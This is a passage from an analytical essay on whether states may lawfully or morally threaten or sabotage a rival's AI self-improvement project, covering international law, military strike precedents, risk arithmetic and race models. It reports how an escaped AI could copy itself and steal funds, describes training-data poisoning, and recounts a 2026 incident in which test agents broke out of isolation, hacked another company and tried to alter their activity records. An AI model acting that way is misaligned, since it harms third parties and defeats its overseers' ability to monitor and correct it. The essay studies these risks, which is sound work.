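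A therefore has difficulty making a legal case against B's project, whether it classifies superintelligence as a weapon or as a civilian technology. B may build a weapon unless it has agreed not to, and A has even less ground for complaint about a civilian technology. States that have renounced nuclear weapons did so by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no comparable treaty forbids a recursion.

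The Court was thinking of a small country's army, and the judges might not have said the same about a machine that could subdue every army at once. States disagreed about how far the passage extended when the International Court of Justice (1996) considered nuclear weapons. Some argued from it that they could use such weapons unless a specific rule forbade them. Others objected that it concerned only the possession of arms, not their threat or use. The Court did not need to settle the point, because the nuclear powers before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted what they could do. Even the narrower reading is enough for B, which so far wants only to possess the technology.

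The same advisory opinion is the main authority on threats. The International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. One of its examples was a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A's threat to B is close to this example, because A wants B to abandon research that B's government allows and may consider vital to its economy.

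Under the Court's rule, a state may threaten force only where using that force would be lawful, even if the threat seems milder than the act and is meant to prevent violence. A state can therefore defend nuclear deterrence in law by saying that it threatens force only in reply to an armed attack. A could lawfully warn B that it will retaliate if B uses superintelligence to attack it, but on the Court's reasoning it cannot lawfully warn B that it will bomb the data centre if the recursion begins.

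Some states made an argument before the Court that was close to the aggression argument, contending that possessing nuclear weapons is in itself an unlawful threat to use force. The Court accepted that possession might suggest a readiness to use the weapons, but said that whether this was an unlawful threat depended on the particular use a state had in mind. If possessing nuclear weapons is not necessarily an unlawful threat, an AI research project can hardly be one automatically.

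The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) reports a unanimous holding that a nuclear threat is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. The Court declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president cast the deciding vote. A defender of the sabotage threat might cite it, since complete subjection to B would surely threaten A's survival. But the judges were considering how far a state may go once it has a right to defend itself, and they did not suggest that fear for its survival creates that right.

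Governments often get away with threatening language. Advisory opinions are not binding, and *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who describes the law on threats as poorly developed beyond the most blatantly aggressive cases. A could exploit this by hinting that a recursion would have grave consequences, but such hints would not provide the clear escalation protocols that MAIM's supporters want. Explaining more precisely what A will destroy and when would make the threat more effective but harder to defend in court.

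### Sabotage below the level of force

A could drop the threat of bombing and rely on cyber sabotage alone. Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its effects with those of conventional weapons. Code that wrecked a data centre's cooling system and burned out its chips would probably count as one. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a harder case. Many lawyers think it was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen observe that no state has said so.

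Corn and Jensen concentrate on data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts the data that an AI system learns from. They think this is unlikely to count as force. It may also take little effort, even against a large system. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), researchers have found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. The harm is hard to predict, since a poisoned model might keep working but behave in ways that neither its builder nor the saboteur expected.

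An operation that falls short of force may still be illegal under the rule against intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another on matters each is entitled to decide for itself (the *domaine réservé*). In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken this rule by training, arming and financing the contras.

Whether data poisoning breaks the rule depends on the saboteur's aim. Corn and Jensen say that corrupting data is not coercive in itself, but may become so if the United States intends to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They cannot be more definite because states have rarely treated cyber operations as coercive intervention. They conclude that some carefully designed operations would be lawful, but say they do not advocate them.

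This gives A a reason not to announce its threat. On Corn and Jensen's view, a covert operation that merely slows a Chinese or American model may be lawful. But A's threat is meant to make B give up the recursion, so once A announces it, the sabotage becomes part of an effort to dictate B's policy, which the rule forbids. B cannot give way to a threat it has never heard of, so the sabotage that is easiest to defend legally also deters least.

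Even the covert version is legally risky. If international law protects a state's right to decide how to develop its own technology, A might deprive B of that right by secretly ruining its national AI project, whether or not A tells B what it wants. Lubin also reports a dispute over whether breaking into another state's networks violates its sovereignty even without coercion. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, doubted that every such intrusion is illegal, while some scholars regard even cyber espionage as a violation. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that since 2015, states working through the UN have also agreed norms against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. These norms are not binding, but they could well cover a data centre that trained AI models and also ran payment systems.

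A state may sometimes respond to another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure, which is a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful. This might excuse sabotage that the rule against intervention normally forbids. But the rival must have acted unlawfully first, and Corn and Jensen conclude that AI research is usually not a prohibited intervention against anyone.

### When is a company's project the state's own act?

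A's complaint is against B, but the work belongs to a company. The UN's International Law Commission set out the standard rules for when a state is responsible for conduct in its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

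The threshold for control is high. In the Nicaragua case the Court found that the United States had helped to choose the contras' targets. But it refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a defence contract, cheap public land or contacts in government would not make a company's conduct attributable to the state, and neither would state ownership alone.

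The recursion would be an act of the state if B's government ordered it and directed the work, or ran it in a national laboratory. The government could also become legally responsible for a project it didn't start. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and chose to prolong it, and the Court held that this made it an act of the Iranian state. A president who declared a private company's recursion to be national policy might likewise make it an act of the state.

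Attribution does not make the conduct wrongful, however. Lubin quotes another of the Commission's articles, under which a state breaches an obligation only if it is bound by that obligation at the time. Since no treaty prohibits a recursion, B could run the entire project from its defence ministry without breaking any rule about AI. B might separately have a duty to prevent serious harm from crossing its borders, but that duty concerns the danger of the work, not whether B is an aggressor.

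A would violate B's rights by bombing the company's building, even though the company is privately owned, because the building is on B's territory.

### How little the law regulates preparation

These rules arguably come into play too late. Lubin makes this criticism in writing about military technology, though he does not discuss superintelligence. He argues that international law concentrates on the start and conduct of wars and barely regulates the peacetime preparations that shape them, such as developing arms, positioning forces in advance, gathering intelligence and training soldiers.

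He illustrates the problem with Emberstrike, an imaginary fleet of AI-controlled drones. Its engineers train it on data from battles in open country, and an army then sends it into a crowded city. The drones mistake people repairing rooftop antennas for fighters and produce more alerts than human operators can check. Civilians die because of choices that engineers made years earlier, at a stage the law barely addresses.

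Lubin finds gaps in each area of law he examines. He considers the Charter's rules on force, threats and intervention too undeveloped to govern most preparations. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, and international courts have rarely pursued companies. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, but the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined it. Of the 174 states that have, only a handful publicly acknowledge carrying out reviews. Such a review would be of little use to A anyway, because it covers whether an army could use a weapon lawfully but not how the weapon would affect the balance of power.

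Lubin wants lawyers to develop a *jus ante bellum*, a law of just preparation for war, through new treaties in some areas and broader readings of existing rules in others. His argument supports the view that the law should cover a dangerous project before anyone is hurt, but not the view that a rival may make up its own rules and enforce them by sabotage until such law exists.

The gap also benefits A. To make its threat credible, A would probably have to plant malware in B's data centres long before the recursion began. Lubin counts such prepositioning as a preparation for war and notes that it may violate sovereignty, but existing law restrains it only weakly. If A may call B's research aggression because of what it could lead to, B can call A's malware aggression for the same reason.

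### Osirak, 1981

Governments have attacked domestic programmes despite the rules, and other states' responses show how much they will tolerate. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51. It said that Iraq intended to make nuclear bombs and use them against Israel. As evidence of hostile intent, it cited Iraq's refusal to recognise Israel and the state of war that Iraq had maintained since 1948. It added that an oil-rich country had little need of such a reactor. It defended the timing of the attack by arguing that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

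The Council unanimously rejected the defence. In Resolution 487, it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof". It recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology and nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The members gave weight to the fact that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. The General Assembly later called the raid an act of aggression.

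The vote is weaker support for a strict rule than it appears. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States had condemned the attack solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves open whether it would have done so if Israel had. The Council imposed no sanctions. Many people admired the raid after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, though their admiration does not change the law. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's leaders began a determined secret weapons programme only after the attack. If she is right, Israel misjudged how far Iraq's weapons effort had gone.

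Like Israel, A wants to strike before the dangerous process is running, but its evidence of intent would be much weaker. The United States and China recognise each other, trade heavily and are not at war. Unlike a reactor in a country full of oil, an AI data centre has obvious commercial uses. A would need something like a captured plan showing that the other state meant to disarm its rivals. The moral test of a sufficient threat seems to require the same kind of evidence.

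### Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so the June 2025 strikes are an important test case. Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists on 13 June. On 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

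The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun to turn it into weapons. Israel's lawyers described the threat as imminent and existential. They also argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, citing Iran's support for armed groups and its two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024. This second argument does not depend on imminence, because a state already fighting lawfully need not justify each new operation separately. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

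The evidence that Iran was building a bomb was mixed. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, well beyond what power stations use, and the day before the attack the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

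States were more divided than in 1981. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and most Arab governments condemned the Israeli attack, and in July the BRICS countries called the strikes on Iran a violation of international law. Emmanuel Macron shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council passed no resolution condemning the attacks, and the United States, which had taken part in them, could have vetoed one.

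Many international lawyers thought the strikes illegal. Marko Milanovic, writing on the blog *EJIL: Talk!* on the day Israel attacked, considered even the broad view of self-defence, which lets a state act at its last opportunity to stop an attack. He saw little evidence that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to using a nuclear weapon once it acquired one. Lawyers who accepted that an armed conflict was already under way could more easily conclude that the strikes were legal.

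Israel and the United States faced few diplomatic consequences for attacking Iran's nuclear programme, which gives some support to the view, which an optimist about MAIM could take, that the law is loosening. Officials in Washington and Beijing will have noticed. But a new customary rule requires states both to act in a certain way and to believe that the law entitles them to do so. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence against a particular enemy, and could point to missile attacks, years of hostile speeches and a breach of inspection duties. A could point to none of these in the case of an AI company. There is also no AI measurement comparable to 60% enrichment, at which civilian explanations start to become implausible.

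### The Gulf data centres, 2026

The attacks that look most like MAIM came in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon data centres. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026), Shahed drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts, and a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Banking and food-delivery services failed across the region. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

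The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran had answered with missiles and drones against neighbouring states. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Hickey and colleagues report the more specific claim that the American military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, think that Iran also wanted to restore deterrence and make America's Gulf allies suffer for the war. None of these reasons involves stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

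Nobody has shown publicly that the centres were doing military work. The Intercept (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Meta are willing partners of the Pentagon, and suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories. Just Security argues more cautiously that a contract between Amazon and the American military does not make every Amazon building a target, and that an army in doubt should presume a building is civilian. If neither side's forces were using these centres or were almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful.

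That analysis belongs to the law of armed conflict, which regulates how states fight once a war has begun and applies equally to aggressor and victim. The article expressly leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain, which is the kind of question A faces. An army at war may bomb an arms factory that it could not have attacked in peacetime, but that does not mean states may bomb each other's factories whenever they feel threatened. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran a few days later, and those strikes are no better as a precedent.

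Later incidents came closer to involving advanced AI but did not change the legal picture. Iran threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, one of the sites built for frontier models, but Help Net Security reports that no strike followed. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), they called this retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power project, and Bahrain had not responded to the claim.

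A war between A and B would not automatically make the AI project a lawful target either. An attacker may hit a data centre that trains or runs military AI, or that will do so, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security adds that having trained a model the military later deployed elsewhere is not enough to make a centre a target. A would therefore need to know what B's forces were getting from the centre, or were almost certain to get. If the company were still automating research into new medicines, a general fear of what that work might lead to would not justify an attack.

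## Does loss of control endanger everyone, including the developer?

A company that starts an intelligence recursion to find new medicines has attacked nobody, but other countries may still have good reason to want it stopped. People who live next to a badly run chemical plant can object to it without thinking the owner wishes them harm. The shared-hazard argument treats the AI project the same way, because most of the people who would suffer from a loss of control never agreed to the risk.

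### How a research project could endanger other countries

Chan, Winter and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that automating AI research could weaken a company's oversight of the systems it builds. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that if AI systems could do expert research at about today's running costs, a single leading company would already have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. As people dropped out of the work, they would lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. The company could ask AI systems to check one another, but nobody has made that reliable, and recent models have been harder to oversee than earlier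 ones. A system with the wrong goals might also corrupt the training of its successors.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers cannot learn to control a recursion by trial and error, because repeated large-scale tests of its later stages would risk the disaster they were meant to prevent. They conclude that if people start a recursion at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. This is a judgement, not the output of a model. It also concerns a full-speed recursion with the safeguards of early 2025, so we can't infer from it how dangerous a slower, better-guarded one would be.

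An AI system could escape human control without hating people. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Whatever its goals, a capable system would be more likely to achieve them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

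After escaping, the system would have little reason to stay in the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues think it could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, or persuade people to leave it running. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking. An escaped system might copy itself into scattered data centres and fund itself with stolen money. "Easily" may be too strong, because an advanced model needs many specialised chips and could run only where it managed to rent or seize them. But even if the AI stayed in one country, a pathogen it designed would spread to others.

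Loss of control would endanger the developer as well as everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the case for racing. They argue that a state has reason to race only if superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of the great powers. If a system that strong escaped control, the state that built it would be as exposed as its enemies. They also think such a system would be especially hard to control, because only very rapid progress could put it so far ahead of everyone else's AI. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

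Loss of control would harm everyone, but profits, prestige and any military lead would go mainly to the builder. A builder that considers only its own interests therefore counts most of the benefit but only its own share of the harm. Economists call the harm to others an externality, and it gives outsiders grounds to object even if the builder is careful and means well.

Loss of control endangers everyone only if the escaped system can withstand a joint effort to stop it, so the shared-hazard argument depends on superintelligence or something close to it. A less capable system that escaped and stole some money would be a matter for the police, perhaps in one country. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies come to rely on AI until they can no longer do without it, and sabotaging one project would do nothing to stop that.

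### Why the developer accepts more risk than its neighbours

A small example shows how far the developer's interests and an outsider's can diverge. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the developer and 10 to the outsider, that loss of control costs each of them 900, and that both stay at zero if the developer holds back. These numbers are purely illustrative. If p is the probability of losing control, the developer does better on average by going ahead when

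100(1 − p) − 900p > 0,

which holds as long as p is below 10%. The outsider does better only when

10(1 − p) − 900p > 0,

which requires p to be below about 1.1%.

The hazard complaint applies when the risk is between those two thresholds. At a risk of 5%, the developer can expect to gain 50 and the outsider to lose 35.5. Above 10%, the developer should stop for its own sake, and the outsider only has to convince it of the facts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control. A developer with these stakes who believed them would not start one.

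But developers may not believe outsiders' warnings. A developer that puts the risk of losing control at 2% will go ahead even if an outsider puts it at 20%, and the two would disagree even if they shared the benefits equally. When several developers each make their own estimate, the most optimistic is the most likely to proceed. The overall risk also grows with the number of developers. If three developers each run an independent 9% risk, all three are acting in their own interests, but the chance that at least one loses control is about 25%.

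Sharing the benefits would narrow the gap. If the outsider stood to gain 60 instead of 10, it would accept a risk of up to 6.25%. If the outsider's gains and losses equaled the developer's, the two thresholds would be the same, and any remaining disagreement would be about the facts.

Competition widens the gap again. Suppose that a rival will win if the developer holds back, and that this would cost the developer 90. It now compares going ahead with a loss of 90 instead of with zero, so it proceeds when

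100(1 − p) − 900p > −90,

or at any risk below 19%. The technology is no safer than before, but the developer will accept nearly twice the danger.

Now suppose that the developer's success would leave the outsider 90 worse off, because the developer would use its new power to dominate other states. The outsider's expected result is −90(1 − p) − 900p, which is negative at every value of p, so the outsider objects even if the developer is certain to keep control. This is the aggression argument. Better safeguards could in principle answer the shared-hazard argument but not this one, because the outsider would still fear the developer's success.

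The figure of 900 is probably too low if loss of control could mean extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk below that. A developer who valued success at 100 would set its limit at three in a million only if it put the cost of catastrophe at about 33 million.

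Hendrycks and colleagues contrast Compton's limit with the double-digit risk of losing control that a government might tolerate if it feared falling behind in an AI race. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They present the atomic scientists' fear as one that arose after Germany's defeat, when the pressure of the race had eased. But in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton dates his conversation with Robert Oppenheimer about the danger to 1942, when both men had to consider that Germany might build a bomb. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, so a dangerous rival does not always make people reckless. The physicists could also calculate the risk from known physics, which AI developers cannot do.

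### What a race does to the risk

The example treats the risk as fixed, but in practice a developer can take more or fewer precautions, and a race gives it a reason to take fewer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

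If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team settles on

s = µ / (en),

or on complete safety if that figure comes to 1 or more. With µ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. Precautions also improve as µ rises, because skill then matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

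A team's enmity, e, is the highest risk it will accept to prevent a rival's success, because it would rather go ahead than see the rival succeed safely as long as s is greater than 1 − e. In the worked example, the developer that loses 90 if its rival wins has an enmity of 0.19, which is the 19% threshold. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster, and no risk is too high.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, µ at 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team knows the other's capability, because a team with a narrow lead then knows that taking many precautions could lose it the race. This complicates the case for MAIM, which needs rivals to watch each other closely, although a state watching for a recursion would use the information to stop it, not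 to decide how many precautions to take itself. The model also includes only teams with some chance of winning, whereas most countries have no project of their own and would share only in the disaster.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and being left behind 0. *Against racing to AGI* describes and rejects the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume. Under those payoffs, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3, so each side races whatever the other does.

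Both descriptions can fit the developer in the worked example, depending on the risk of catastrophe. Below 10%, it races even if its rival holds back. Between 10% and 19%, it races only if it expects the rival to win otherwise, so trust could keep it from racing. Above 19%, it holds back whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues find similar thresholds in a fuller model that also allows for unequal capabilities and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that a racing state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would put the developer in the example in the middle band.

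Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a reasonable government might proceed despite serious danger. The United States puts its own risk of losing control at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will proceed. The example also complicates a third country's complaint about the American project. The third country cares mainly about loss of control, and if China's project had a 50% chance of ending that way, the risk from China would be 20% times 50%, or 10%. Stopping only the American project would then not make the third country any safer.

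### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, the argument rested almost entirely on theory. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

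The incident fits the shared-hazard pattern quite well. The developer meant no harm, its oversight failed, and the damage fell partly on a company that had no say in the tests. OpenAI was not the only organisation to have trouble. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's account of an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during testing. In June, an agent had reportedly opened files on an Australian government portal. If so, such incidents can affect a state's systems as well as a company's.

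In these incidents, AI agents acted without permission across organisations and probably across borders, but the incidents do not show that anybody has built a system that people cannot stop. OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack, because they were taking a hacking test, but they chose the wrong target and broke out of isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Chan and colleagues treat the attack as a warning that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that nobody could easily contain, although this has not happened.

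The causes are also uncertain. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need to do much more, including running the models, reproducing the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar episodes.

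One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. An optimist could answer that developers learn from failures they survive, and that this one exposed weaknesses while the agents were still fairly limited. Both could be right. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of what its agents are doing, but much weaker evidence about whether a company that lost track of a superintelligence could recover.

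### How likely is a disaster?

Sceptics about a recursion have a strong case. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, count the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) among the best opposing arguments. Thorstad thinks that people who expect machine intelligence to grow explosively have not justified that assumption. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress tends to stall at whatever step is slowest to improve.

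Chan and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and try to measure one of them. They use r, the returns to research effort, to compare how fast an automated workforce grows with how fast its work gets harder. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

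Other factors might well prevent or slow an explosion. The estimates come from limited historical data and simplified models. Chan and colleagues add that, on the little evidence available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments needed ever more computing power as models grew, and nobody knows whether they would. Training runs, which can now take three months or more, could also slow the process. Recursive improvement at that speed might still go wrong, but people would have months between generations to notice.

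Other sceptics doubt that a very capable system would turn against human interests, or think the question too vague to answer. Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it doesn't show that the threat is probable. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

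Surveys of AI experts have not settled the matter, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system could seek power and fail, so this is not a forecast of disaster. Roussel and colleagues say that median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome. They base their own estimate of 15% partly on these answers, and admit that the studies involve a lot of uncertainty.

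A sceptic can also accept that the risk is serious but deny that stopping a project would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need their help. If so, a halt would delay the solution along with the danger. This argument supports slowing down less than the thresholds suggest. It is less persuasive when recursive self-improvement is running at full speed, because the systems would be changing faster than anyone could study them.

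For the outsider in the worked example, it matters whether the risk is above or below about 1%. A sceptic therefore cannot answer the complaint just by saying that disaster is unlikely, because a disaster with a 3% chance is also unlikely, yet well above that threshold. He would need good evidence that the risk is tiny, and the present evidence does not support such confidence.

If a large enough disaster makes even a minute probability intolerable, anyone with a frightening story could use the same arithmetic to demand a halt to any research. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. The opponents were entitled to an answer because they would have been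 among the victims, and the answer they got was a good one. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment. But a reasonable demand for evidence does not establish a right to use force, and nobody should have bombed the collider while the physicists were working out their reply.

### Is a reckless builder like an attacker?

An attacker means to harm someone, while a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's safety. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 8% and proceeds because the expected profit is good enough would be reckless towards outsiders, even if it sincerely hoped nobody would be hurt. A developer that had investigated carefully and reasonably believed the risk to be negligible would be innocent even if it was wrong, but outsiders would be in the same danger as with the reckless one.

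Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters in self-defense. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above you. The man will crush you unless you deflect him with your awning, which will kill him. Thomson thinks you may deflect him, even though he is not at fault and is not even acting, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Her account rules out killing a bystander to save yourself, since the bystander is not going to violate your rights.

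Jeff McMahan thinks that whether someone is liable to attack depends on their responsibility for the danger. The falling man bears none, so on McMahan's view he is no more liable than a bystander is. McMahan contrasts him with a driver who maintains her car well and drives carefully, but whose car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. She is hardly to blame, but she chose an activity that she knew could endanger others, so McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may kill her if he has no other way to survive.

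Both accounts would therefore permit some force against an AI developer whose project was about to kill people, whatever its intentions. They differ more over how much force. Thomson does not base the right of defence on fault, so an innocent developer would have little more protection than a reckless one. McMahan gives more weight to the degree of responsibility, and argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers should show restraint towards child soldiers, even at some extra risk to themselves. By the same reasoning, a state should accept more danger to spare a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution than to spare one that had ignored warnings.

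Neither philosopher's case quite matches an AI project, because the falling man and the runaway car will kill unless somebody stops them. If a project carries a 10% risk, a state that destroys it has a 90% chance of destroying something harmless. Every driver who leaves home creates a small chance of killing a pedestrian, but a driver becomes liable to be shot only when the car veers.

Much of the moral dispute about recursion is about when the danger is great enough to justify force. If loss of control is the likely result of a full-speed recursion, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, then starting one is like letting a car run towards a pedestrian, and the case for stopping it by force is serious. If the risk is 2%, the developer is more like someone setting out in a dangerous vehicle. Other people could fairly demand an inspection or better brakes, and perhaps take away the keys, but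 an attack that might kill the driver would be much harder to defend. Demands for safety measures could also have a legal basis, since states may owe one another a duty of care.

The kind of force matters too. Thomson and McMahan were writing about killing, and a cyberattack that spoils a training run may injure nobody, so a state could justify it against a merely careless developer more easily than it could justify a missile. However, a data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, and the night staff probably had no part in the decision to begin a recursion, so they are bystanders or close to it. The company directors' recklessness might make them liable to some harm, but it could not make anyone else in the building liable.

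## Who may enforce a limit on a danger that all states share?

A developer that takes reckless risks may be liable to some force, but that does not mean any particular state may use it. If a factory's boiler is likely to explode, everyone on the street has grounds to complain, but most countries leave it to an inspector to shut the factory down. States have no such authority above them. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined people living without a government, each entitled to punish wrongdoers. He recognized that this would be a problem because everyone would be the judge in his own case.

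If state A may stop state B's recursive self-improvement because loss of control would endanger everyone, every other state may do the same, based on its own estimate of the risk. A state that distrusts A's safeguards would then be allowed to sabotage A's project. Existing law gives A some ways to object to a dangerous project and one possible excuse for breaking the rules. People who want more than that have proposed treaties, starting with one on atomic energy in 1946.

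### What B owes its neighbours

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. But it let the smelter stay open, with limits on its emissions and instruments to record them.

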